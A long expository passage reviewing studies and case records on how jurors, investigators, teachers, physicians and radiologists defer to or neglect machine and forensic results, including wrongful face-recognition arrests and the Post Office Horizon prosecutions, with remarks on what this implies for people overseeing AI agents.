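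A machine's findings usually reach a jury through a human expert, whose qualities may matter more than the technology. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), by Jonathan Koehler and colleagues, used an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation to examine three influences on how jurors judge forensic testimony. The main result, according to Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors*, was that the expert's experience influenced jurors more than the science did. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three experiments with 1,853 mock jurors on "touch DNA", the traces that people leave on objects they handle. Neither the expert's education nor hands-on work with the evidence consistently affected verdicts. People who found the explanation more satisfying thought the witness more expert and were more likely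 to return the verdict that the testimony supported, though people can find an explanation satisfying without being able to tell whether it is correct.

Learning that an expert has used AI may reduce trust. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project at the University of Lynchburg, participants read about a defendant with psychopathic traits and rated an expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly when they learned that he or she had used AI. They may have doubted the AI's accuracy, or they may have felt that an expert should do the work personally. Late disclosure could also make any kind of help look suspicious. A comparison group that learned equally late that the expert had consulted a colleague would help test this.

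Completed jury experiments on face recognition are hard to find, possibly in part because jurors seldom hear about face recognition matches. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* describes a plan to have students at Texas A&M University–San Antonio judge a case based on a face recognition match, an eyewitness or other physical evidence, but gives no results. *Witness-Washing* (2025) quotes an American court's view that a computerised identification is "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track". If so, detectives are usually the people who might trust face recognition too readily.

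Juries do hear results from DNA software, which calculates how strongly a mixed sample from several people points to a suspect. The Federal Judicial Center, which provides research and education for the American federal courts, warns that the software will report a result whatever the quality of the sample. Jurors who treated its numbers as participants in the FRStat experiment did could give a poor sample as much weight as a good one. An experiment could test whether jurors weigh evidence differently when it comes from a machine by attributing the same DNA result, with the same error rate, to an analyst for some jurors and to software for others. Rogers and Vanderplas always combined analyst and software, and Thompson and Newman used only a human expert.

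In the closest existing comparison, the face-matching study by Howard and colleagues, a label had nearly the same effect whether people thought it came from a computer or a human reviewer. Together with the bullet and sentencing experiments, this study gives little support to the idea that people find evidence more convincing merely because a machine produced it. A strong reputation like that of DNA evidence seems to matter more, and most AI systems have not had decades of courtroom success to build one.

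### Realism, deliberation and attention

Most of these mock jurors read a short summary at home, with no defendant in front of them and no consequences for a mistake. Rogers and Vanderplas's participants typically finished in about 18 minutes and read only the testimony about the gun. A real jury would have heard other witnesses, whose testimony might have made the match seem more or less plausible. Thompson and Newman's participants had an average age of 34 and received 70 cents each, so they may not have been typical of real jurors, but members of jury pools in other studies did not treat DNA as conclusive either.

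Real jurors also deliberate, which could correct a fallacy if one juror spots it or spread it if a confident juror falls for it. Xie reanalysed an experiment in which 275 people discussed a sexual assault trial by text with two simulated jurors. Some simulated jurors introduced false details about the case. Participants later attributed 27% of the false details favouring the prosecution to the trial itself, compared with 13% of those favouring the defence. The false details had no measurable effect on participants' views about guilt, but the experiment shows that discussion can add errors to what jurors remember.

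Online experiments also filter out inattentive people. Watamura and colleagues excluded about half of their participants for getting at least one of three questions about the case wrong, such as whether the woman had used a knife. The results for the judge and the AI were similar when Xie put these participants back in. Thompson and Newman made people reread the material until they answered every factual question correctly. Such checks are sensible in a study of how people weigh evidence they have read, but they exclude the people most like an overseer who clicks "Allow" without reading the request, or make them reread until they know the facts.

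## Experiments in which investigators and others review a machine's answer

Unlike mock jurors, who hear about a match but cannot compare the prints or faces themselves, investigators can often check a machine's answer against the material it concerns. So can many people who oversee AI. Researchers study such reviewers by showing people a machine's answer next to the material, such as two photographs or a pupil's exercise, and recording how far they follow the answer.

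Researchers can measure how much a machine's answer influences people by changing the answer. To find out whether people defer to machines in particular, researchers also have to show some participants the same answer and tell them it came from a person. People defer to colleagues too, so if reviewers miss an error equally often whether they are told it came from a machine or a person, that is no evidence of a special faith in machines.

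### Fingerprints and faces

When police search for a crime-scene fingerprint in an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), the computer lists similar prints, most similar first, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. In an experiment reported in 2012, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues moved the matching print up or down the list. Twenty-three examiners received 3,680 lists of 15 prints as part of their normal casework. They missed more matches when the matching print was far down the list. They also declared more false matches with prints near the top, sometimes when the true match was further down. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) adds that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first.

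The matching print's similarity score made no difference, so the examiners were apparently responding only to the order. In ordinary casework most matches are at the top of the list, so an examiner who looks hardest there is saving effort by relying on an accurate belief about the system. That habit fails when the match is twelfth, but an examiner can have it without believing that the computer never errs. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police force that is considering removing the scores and shuffling the list. Dror's evidence suggests that shuffling the list would matter more than removing the scores, though it would also remove a useful guide to where the match probably is.

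Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 American adults online and showed them a surveillance image of a robber beside three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the top score as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the scores had no effect on whom they named as the robber. Of the 110 people who named someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score and 33.6% chose the one with the lowest.

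In another search, the same participants saw biographical details instead of scores. The candidate with convictions for similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, one who had been in prison when the crime took place received 26%, and one who had served in the military received 23%. A suspect's past therefore influenced decisions when a computer's score did not. Race may explain part of this difference, since the search with scores used white faces, the other used black faces, and most participants were white. Participants may also have seen little difference between 84 and 98, since all three scores sound high.

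Every candidate was innocent, so the 74% of participants who named one in the search with scores and the 57% who did so in the search with biographies were all wrong. Seeing any high score may have encouraged people to name somebody, but no group saw the same faces without scores for comparison. Many participants also paid little attention. When asked to pick the true statements about the candidates from a list of six, only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The participants had no training, but according to a government report that Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed any formal training in it.

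Howard and colleagues compared labels from a computer with labels from a person in their face-matching experiment. The labels changed how readily volunteers called two photographs a match, but not how well they told faces apart. Before the task, each volunteer said whether they trusted the source they were about to hear from. Similar shares trusted computers and other people (56% and 53%), but 18% distrusted other people and only 8% distrusted a computer. This difference did not affect their answers. Changing a label from "different people" to "same person" raised the rate of false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it came from a computer and 8.3 when it came from a person.

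The volunteers had no time limit. For borderline pairs, the label moved their answers by about one step on the scale, for example from unsure to leaning slightly towards a match. The labels did not lower the volunteers' sensitivity, which is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces.

### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark differently when told that an AI proposed it. They randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to four versions of an online survey. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct, so they could work out the right mark. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and half that an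 AI grading system had. The proposed mark was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the pupil deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and the pupil deserved 2. The teachers then entered the mark they would give.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers were on average 1.4 points out if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county raised the difference to 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%.

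When the proposed mark was too lenient, teachers were off by 1.9 points with the human label and 1.8 with the AI label. This difference was not reliable, but its confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, which is better evidence that the direction of the error matters.

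Most of the error that teachers let through was unrelated to the AI label. When they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, they were still 1.4 points out, although they only had to count the correct answers. The AI label added an estimated 0.3 points at most. Some teachers may have been in a hurry, since the typical teacher finished all 21 questions in about seven minutes and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Others may have been reluctant to overrule an earlier marker, or may not have thought that every correct answer was worth two points.

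The teachers also had a lower opinion of the AI than of the colleague. On scales from −5 to 5, they rated its ability, intentions, fairness and sense of responsibility less favourably, by around two points when the mark was lenient. In general questions at the end of the survey, they were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade work at all. Yet when a mark was too harsh, they corrected less of the error if it came from the AI.

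Goulas and colleagues tried to explain this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. For example, the label might change how able the marker seems, which might in turn affect how much of the error a teacher leaves in place. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the indirect effect. For harsh marks, the indirect effect through perceived ability was 0.22 points, or 73% of the total, and the one through perceived responsibility was 0.14 points, or 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two perceptions overlap. They conclude that teachers accept a strict AI mark when they see the system as competent and accountable.

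There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. Teachers rated the marker after choosing their own mark, so those who had let the 5 stand had a motive to call the marker competent. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the teachers' perceptions of the marker, so a trusting temperament could have produced both a high rating and a small correction. The explanation also requires the AI label to have raised the marker's apparent ability, but the paper reports that teachers thought the AI less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient versions. The difference was smaller for harsh marks, perhaps because strictness looks like competence.

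The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they do not support the hope that people who are comfortable with technology will oversee it better.

### What people say about machines and how far they follow them

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, 2025) looked for the same mismatch between what people say and what they do in criminal justice. They surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or the law, including paralegals, lawyers and a few judges. In the first of three experiments, respondents read profiles of defendants and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise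 their own. The second estimate was the same number whether respondents read that it came from an experienced judge, a survey of 286 people like themselves, or an algorithm.

A respondent who first estimated 40%, saw an estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would have given the advice a weight of one half. Seventy-nine per cent of respondents gave the advice less than half weight. Respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's.

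In the second experiment, respondents imagined they were a judge deciding whether to grant police a warrant to search the home of a robbery suspect. The identification was always 75% sure, but it came from an anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a face recognition program. Support for the warrant was about 5% higher with face recognition than with the informant, and almost the same as with the eyewitness.

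The exception was sentencing, where an adviser recommended two years for a cocaine offence with a guideline range of 5 to 15 years. Respondents stayed closer to this advice when it came from a probation officer or the prosecution than from a judge or an algorithm. Leniency is unexpected from a prosecutor, which may make the advice more persuasive. Respondents may also accept a machine's forecast more readily than its recommended punishment.

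Many respondents voiced doubts about the algorithms they had just followed. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after adopting the algorithm's estimates completely, while another wrote "Algorithms are good" after giving its estimates no weight. But an automated analysis of everyone's comments on the first experiment found slightly more positive sentiment about the algorithm than about the judge or the survey, so on average people favored the same source in their comments as in their decisions. People who distrust an algorithm can still sensibly move their estimates a little towards its forecast, since even a mediocre forecast contains some information. Kennedy and colleagues measured how much the advice influenced people, which is overreliance only if the advice was wrong.

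In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with guidance, which was right for half of the faces and wrong for the rest. Some participants thought the guidance came from an AI, and the others thought it came from other people. The first group was right 66% of the time and the second 67%, and both groups followed the guidance about equally often.

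In the study by Pearson and colleagues, participants agreed with right guidance on about 30 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on about 17 of 40. In an earlier study without guidance, people were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 27 of the 40 faces where it was right and 13 of the 40 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore raised agreement by about four faces in 40 whether it was right or wrong, and participants showed little ability to tell when to follow it. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was useful.

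Participants' reports of their own use of the guidance were fairly informative. Those who said they had always used it agreed with wrong guidance on 20 faces, compared with 14 for those who said they had not used it. Both groups agreed with correct guidance equally often. Pearson and colleagues think the first group misremembered, because it followed the guidance on only 50 of the 80 faces. But the question was whether participants had used the guidance to help them decide, which they could have done without always following it.

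Among people who received guidance from an AI, those with more favourable attitudes to AI did worse at the task. There was no significant relationship between attitudes and performance in the group with human guidance. This fits the idea that liking AI makes people less careful with it. However, only one of the two attitude scales showed the relationship, and a significant result in one group and a null result in the other don't prove that the groups differ.

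None of these studies asked people whether they thought the machine could be wrong, but some participants in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* said that it could not. Their task was to identify a terrorist. Without advice, essentially nobody chose person C. When participants read that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, making C the most common choice. Everyone who chose C after reading this then explained why. One wrote, "I think that advanced artificial intelligence cannot be wrong," and others said that AI makes no mistakes or does not lie.

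This is about as direct a statement of infallibility belief as research on AI has produced, but it is weak evidence that the belief caused the choice. The participants gave their reasons afterwards, and some said only that they trusted the AI or that relying on it seemed wise. The researchers asked only people who had followed the AI, so the 65% who chose someone else may have included many who also thought that AI makes no mistakes. In the unadvised group, no more than 34% agreed on anyone, which suggests that most people were guessing. Someone who has no idea of the answer can reasonably follow the only apparent source of information.

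### Physicians who could see the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers who start with too much trust in a machine correct themselves once they see how its answers turn out. The reviewers were physicians recruited online. In the first experiment, 105 of them treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. They read that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

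The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the second group had about five fewer recoveries per physician than if it had been treated at the same rate as the first. The physicians later rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

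In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was zero. Their treatment decisions limited the evidence they saw. A typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, which looks like success, but had only six or seven untreated patients in that group from whom to learn that recovery was just as likely without the drug. Similarly, an overseer who rarely checks an AI system's work learns about its errors slowly.

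In the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they distributed the drug, although Vinas and colleagues had expected that both would. This counts against the explanation that conscious belief in the machine misled the physicians. So does an earlier study by the same group, in which a classification misled members of the public in the same way even though the researchers had not attributed it to an AI. Medicine depends on classifying patients, and physicians have good reason to assume that somebody has validated a classification before they see it. With real patients, they would also have had a medical history to consult.

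### When people give the machine too little weight

In another experiment, radiologists made the opposite mistake. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Few of these diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

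The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but by less than its accuracy justified, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated its prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of disease. The combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, if the two readings were independent evidence, but they are still 4 to 1, or 80%, if both readings rest entirely on the same shadow.

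In the paper's mathematical model, double counting can make the AI's help harmful, but giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself, because using part of some good information is still better than having none. With both mistakes together, the AI's predictions improved radiologists' assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

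Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found similar neglect among ordinary people who were paid to judge whether factual statements were true. They saw the probability that GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, assigned to each statement. When the model was confident, participants would have been right more often by following it.

The cause was that participants put too much faith in their own impressions of each statement. They did not distrust the AI, and they responded to its predictions about as strongly as they should have. This matters for the theory that people are sceptical of machines, because someone can have an accurate view of a machine and still underweight its answer. Such a person would benefit little from evidence that the AI is reliable and needs instead to learn how often their own judgement is wrong.

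The participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, as the third explanation of missed errors would predict, but this only slightly affected the quality of their judgements. Errors in combining the AI's prediction with their own view accounted for at least 7.7% of their wrong answers. Results were best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Seeing the AI's prediction in those remaining cases gave people almost no benefit. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best combination of people and AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As models improve, an overseer who overrules them as often as before will more often be wrong to do so.

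### What separates deference from neglect

The two sets of findings look contradictory, but they come from experiments with machines of very different quality.

| Experiment | The machine's answers | Effect of crediting the same answers to a person | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | No better than chance | None | Leaned towards the label |
| Stewart and Kukucka | Random scores | Not tested | Changed ratings but not choices |
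| Goulas and colleagues | Always wrong | More correction of harsh marks | Corrected about half of a harsh error |
| Pearson and colleagues | Right half the time | None | Leaned towards the guidance |
| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless groups | Not tested | Followed the groups despite the results |
| Agarwal and colleagues, X-rays | Better than 78% of reviewers | Not tested | Gave them too little weight |
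| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Often better than reviewers when confident | Not tested | Gave them too little weight |

The experiments that found too much deference all used wrong or worthless machine answers, while the two that found neglect used good ones. A habit of moving partway towards the machine's answer could produce both results. Suppose the correct mark is 8 and a teacher always moves a third of the way from their own mark to the machine's. If the teacher's mark is 8 and the machine's is 5, the teacher settles on 7 and appears to trust the machine too much. If the teacher's mark is 5 and the machine's is 8, the teacher settles on 6 and appears to trust it too little. Most of Kennedy's respondents gave advice less than half the weight whatever its source, so a moderate pull towards any advice may describe people's behaviour better than blind faith or aversion.

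People who know nothing about a machine's record, like Howard's volunteers, can reasonably give its answer some weight. The Greek teachers had a checklist and the physicians had a record of recoveries, so their errors are better evidence of misplaced deference. But the teachers also deferred to a colleague, and the physicians' ratings of the AI did not predict what they did.

Reviewers' own knowledge probably matters too. Kennedy's respondents had to commit to a forecast before they saw the advice, and many cited their years of experience to explain their answers. The fact-checkers relied too much on their own impressions. People can be overconfident in this way only if they have an opinion of their own, and those who have none, like many of those asked to find the terrorist, have little basis for questioning the machine's answer. Expertise does not guarantee resistance, though, because the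 physicians had plenty of general expertise but no knowledge of the invented drug.

The form of the answer may also matter. A single mark or label doesn't show when the machine is unsure, while the radiologists and fact-checkers saw probabilities. In principle, people can use a probability to decide when to defer, but the radiologists followed the AI too little when it was confident and were misled when it was not. No experiment here gave the same reviewers the same answers in both forms, so any effect of the format is a guess. The direction of the error also mattered for the teachers, since the AI label reliably reduced their corrections only when the proposed mark was too harsh.

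These features suggest that the overseer of an AI agent is more likely to defer to it than to neglect what it says. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI has already read the X-ray, but someone who receives a request to delete temporary files has usually not looked in the folder. They have no answer of their own to be overconfident about, and unless they look, they can judge only the agent's description.

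## Case records of convictions and arrests that rested on machine or forensic results

Court and police records describe innocent people who were jailed after a fingerprint examiner, a face recognition program or an accounting system implicated them. The decision makers were often professionals, and their mistakes had serious consequences that mistakes in the experiments did not, so these records are a useful check on the laboratory findings. But such cases usually attract attention only after something has gone wrong, so we can learn little from them about how often people trust machines too much.

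### Fingerprints in the cases of innocent defendants

Studies of wrongful convictions usually collect cases in which forensic evidence falsely incriminated someone. Cole and Schamp (2026), in *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases*, instead looked for every case in which an examiner had reported on fingerprints, whether or not the result helped the defendant. They searched the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of Americans convicted and later cleared because of new evidence of innocence. Of the 3,250 cases it held in January 2023, 218 involved a fingerprint report.

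Fingerprint evidence counted against the innocent defendant in 145 of these cases (about 67%) and pointed towards innocence in 66 (about 30%). In the table, "exclusion" means a finding that a person did not leave the print.

| Fingerprint evidence | Cases | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion that later changed, or evidence missed or undisclosed at first | 79 | Against the defendant |
| Undisputed match to the defendant | 41 | Against the defendant |
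| Undisputed match to a co-defendant | 23 | Against the defendant |
| Undisputed match to the victim, in an incriminating place | 2 | Against the defendant |
| Undisputed exclusion, nearly always of the defendant | 55 | Towards innocence |
| Undisputed match to another suspect | 11 | Towards innocence |
| Neutral evidence | 7 | Neither |

Only 12 of the 145 cases involved an identification that another expert later rejected or could not confirm. In 23 others, the original examiners failed to identify the source of a print. Cole and Schamp count these failures as working against the defendant because better work would have helped the defence. One of these defendants, James Blackmon, was convicted of murder in 1988 even though examiners had excluded him as the source of a print from the bathroom where the crime took place. He was not cleared until 2019, after examiners had matched the print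 to another man.

Most of the undisputed matches to defendants could have been correct, because in 33 of the 41 cases the defendant had an innocent reason to have touched the object. Alan Beaman's fingerprints were on his murdered ex-girlfriend's clock radio, which he had often used while they were dating. The jurors who convicted him could have been right to believe the examiner but wrong to treat the prints as evidence of guilt, and learning the error rate of fingerprint comparison would not have helped them.

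Lana Canen's case fits the usual pattern of misplaced trust much better. In 2005 an Indiana court convicted her and Andrew Royer of murdering a 94-year-old neighbour. A detective testified that Canen had left a fingerprint on a tub of pill bottles in the victim's apartment. The other evidence was a statement by another resident and a confession by Royer, who has an intellectual disability. An independent expert later concluded that the print was not Canen's, and the detective admitted his mistake.

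Ignacio Dealba's jury had forensic evidence in his favor. Two robbers in Las Vegas had escaped in a BMW, and examiners excluded Dealba as the source of 11 fingerprints found in the car. An off-duty police officer identified Dealba, who is Hispanic, as the robber who had shot at him, although he had earlier described that robber as Black. The car also led investigators to a man who named Dealba as his accomplice. The jury convicted Dealba on this evidence in 2006, and the case against him collapsed three years later.

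In Dealba's case, the court gave the fingerprint result less weight than the testimony of two doubtful witnesses, so blind trust in forensic science cannot easily explain convictions like this one. Cole and Schamp found 60 cases in which courts convicted defendants despite fingerprint evidence that gave at least moderate support to their innocence. The support was strong in 19 of them. Timothy Bridges went to prison for a sexual assault even though the bloody palm print on the victim's bedroom wall was neither his nor hers.

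However, jurors can convict after an exclusion without doubting the examiner. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 20 to 1, and there is an even chance that a print on a bathroom fitting came from somebody unconnected with the crime. Examiners would then exclude a guilty defendant half the time and an innocent one almost always, so an exclusion lowers the odds to 10 to 1, still enough to convict under Blackstone's maxim. If the print is in blood and has only a 5% chance of belonging to anyone but the culprit, an exclusion lowers the odds to even. A juror who fully trusted fingerprint examiners should therefore have acquitted Bridges, but might reasonably have convicted a defendant excluded only as the source of the bathroom print.

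Cole and Schamp think these convictions support mock-jury studies in which people gave exclusions too little weight. The registry cannot show how common that mistake is, because it omits defendants whom juries acquitted after an exclusion.

### The claim that fingerprint examiners never err

According to Cole and Schamp, fingerprint examiners called their evidence "infallible" for nearly a century, and police and prosecutors helped persuade the public of it. Courts took the claim seriously. Examiners who put their error rate at zero typically argued that the method could not fail if properly applied, and blamed any mistake on the individual examiner. This made the claim almost impossible to refute, since no proven error could count against the method. It also didn't help jurors, who needed to know how often a reported match was wrong for any reason.

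Few forensic errors came to light, partly because people had little reason to look for them after a conviction. Cole and Schamp believe one went unacknowledged in the case of Jimmie Gardner, a minor league baseball player convicted of attacks in West Virginia. Examiners matched his fingerprint to one on a vase in the home of two of the victims, where he said he had never been. His blood type did not match the evidence from the sexual assault, but a forensic analyst misled the jury about this. After the analyst's misconduct came out, a court cleared Gardner, who then had nothing to gain from disputing the fingerprint. The state was reluctant to expose a second forensic failure. As a result, no expert has declared the match an error, and counts of known errors leave it out.

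A court convicted Stephan Cowans because of an erroneous fingerprint identification. He knew the identification was wrong, yet he said he would have voted to convict himself if he had been on the jury. His remark suggests how strong the reputation of fingerprints was, although he may also have had the rest of the prosecution's case in mind. Cases like his eventually discredited the claim that fingerprint identification was infallible.

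### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Face recognition software has never had a comparable reputation in court, and police departments commonly warn officers that its results are only leads. Yet police have repeatedly arrested innocent people after a false match. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) reported at least eight cases in January 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of those arrested, knew of 15 in June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

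The rise from nine to 15 that spring reflects when cases became public, not when police made the arrests. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists 14 people, 11 of whom were arrested before 2025. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, but her case became public only in 2026. The true number is probably higher. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the 2024 Kentucky arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not on the ACLU's list. Prosecutors dropped the fraud charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to continue, ruling that police may not arrest someone based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI."

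Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases because nobody knows how many arrests followed correct matches. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but the known errors come from the whole country, so dividing them by one city's arrests would be meaningless. The number of errors is also uncertain, because defendants who never learn about a search can't report that it was wrong. Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* explains that police often put the software's candidate in a photo lineup and then tell the court only that a witness picked him out. Rouse estimates that American police use face recognition in tens or hundreds of thousands of investigations a year, yet appellate courts have examined it in only three decisions.

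The known cases show that officers missed obvious signs of error. Yu and Wessler point out that Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the carjacker was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they were looking for. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Officers with a general faith in forensic technology should have wanted those results, so a better explanation may be that they thought they had already found the culprit.

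### How a "93% match" led to an arrest

The details of the case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which presents only his side of a lawsuit. In November 2023, a man in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's with him. An officer used his phone to photograph security footage on a computer screen. The pictures were low-resolution, and the man's face was at an angle and partly in shadow.

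A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the pictures through face recognition software and emailed the result to Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer. In his notes, O'Connell described it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure was a similarity score, a measure of how alike the two images were, not the probability that they showed the same man. Florida's database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even if only one image in a million reached such a score by coincidence, a search would find about 38 images of other people.

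According to the complaint, the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many candidates the software had returned, how the others had scored or that the pictures were poor. The email also did not say that the match was only a lead. But O'Connell's own department had a written policy that called such results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own identification, without specifying how.

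O'Connell did look for more evidence. On the day of the email he telephoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell later requested data from licence plate readers, which had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. This was weak evidence of innocence, since Dillon could have travelled in another car or avoided the readers. The restaurant's manager had already provided a better clue by describing the suspect as a regular customer, which was hardly plausible for a man who lived 300 miles away.

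Another officer then showed the manager six photographs, and she was "100%" sure that Dillon was the man. Her choice did not independently confirm the software's match, because the software had picked Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, and the police had chosen the other five men for their resemblance to Dillon. An innocent lookalike will usually be the closest match to the culprit in such a lineup, so the witness is likely to repeat the software's mistake. Witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 known cases. A detective who was sceptical of face recognition but trusted eyewitnesses could therefore have made the same arrests.

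According to the complaint, O'Connell did not compare Dillon's scar with the footage, look for clearer pictures from the suspect's earlier visits or show any photographs to the girl. He also never asked McDonald's for the order or payment records, although the suspect had apparently ordered his food online. After six months with no entries in the file, he applied for an arrest warrant in July 2024. The application included the 93% match and the manager's choice, but left out Dillon's denial, where he lived, the licence plate search and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

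Dillon remembers O'Connell telling him by phone, "I'm convinced it was you." If Dillon remembers correctly, the remark is rare evidence of what an officer believed, but it does not show why he believed it. O'Connell said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, so he may have relied on his own comparison of the two, perhaps after the score had influenced him. Police officers also sometimes exaggerate their certainty to get a confession. Automation bias could explain why O'Connell skipped some checks, but not why he left out the results of the checks he did make.

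### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

In the British Post Office scandal, the Post Office defended the records of Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. It prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, when Horizon showed that money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data. The software was faulty, and many of the shortfalls did not exist.

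English law made these prosecutions easier. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that courts in England and Wales treat a computer as having worked correctly unless there is evidence that it did not. According to Computer Weekly, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was operating properly until Parliament repealed it in 1999. Parliament was following a recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby suggests that the presumption seems sensible because computers do such impressive things that people assume they must be reliable. The presumption also saves courts from having to examine how a system works.

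The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but the presumption that a computer was working correctly gives it one of the facts it needs. A sub-postmaster who said the money had never been missing needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of AI in criminal justice, argues that this undermines the presumption of innocence.

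Suppose that in a given month one sub-postmaster in 10,000 steals from the branch, while the software wrongly reports a shortfall at one branch in 1,000. False shortfalls would then outnumber real thefts by about ten to one. A court that presumes the computer was right in effect treats the probability of a false shortfall as zero and leaves the defendant to show that the software was wrong.

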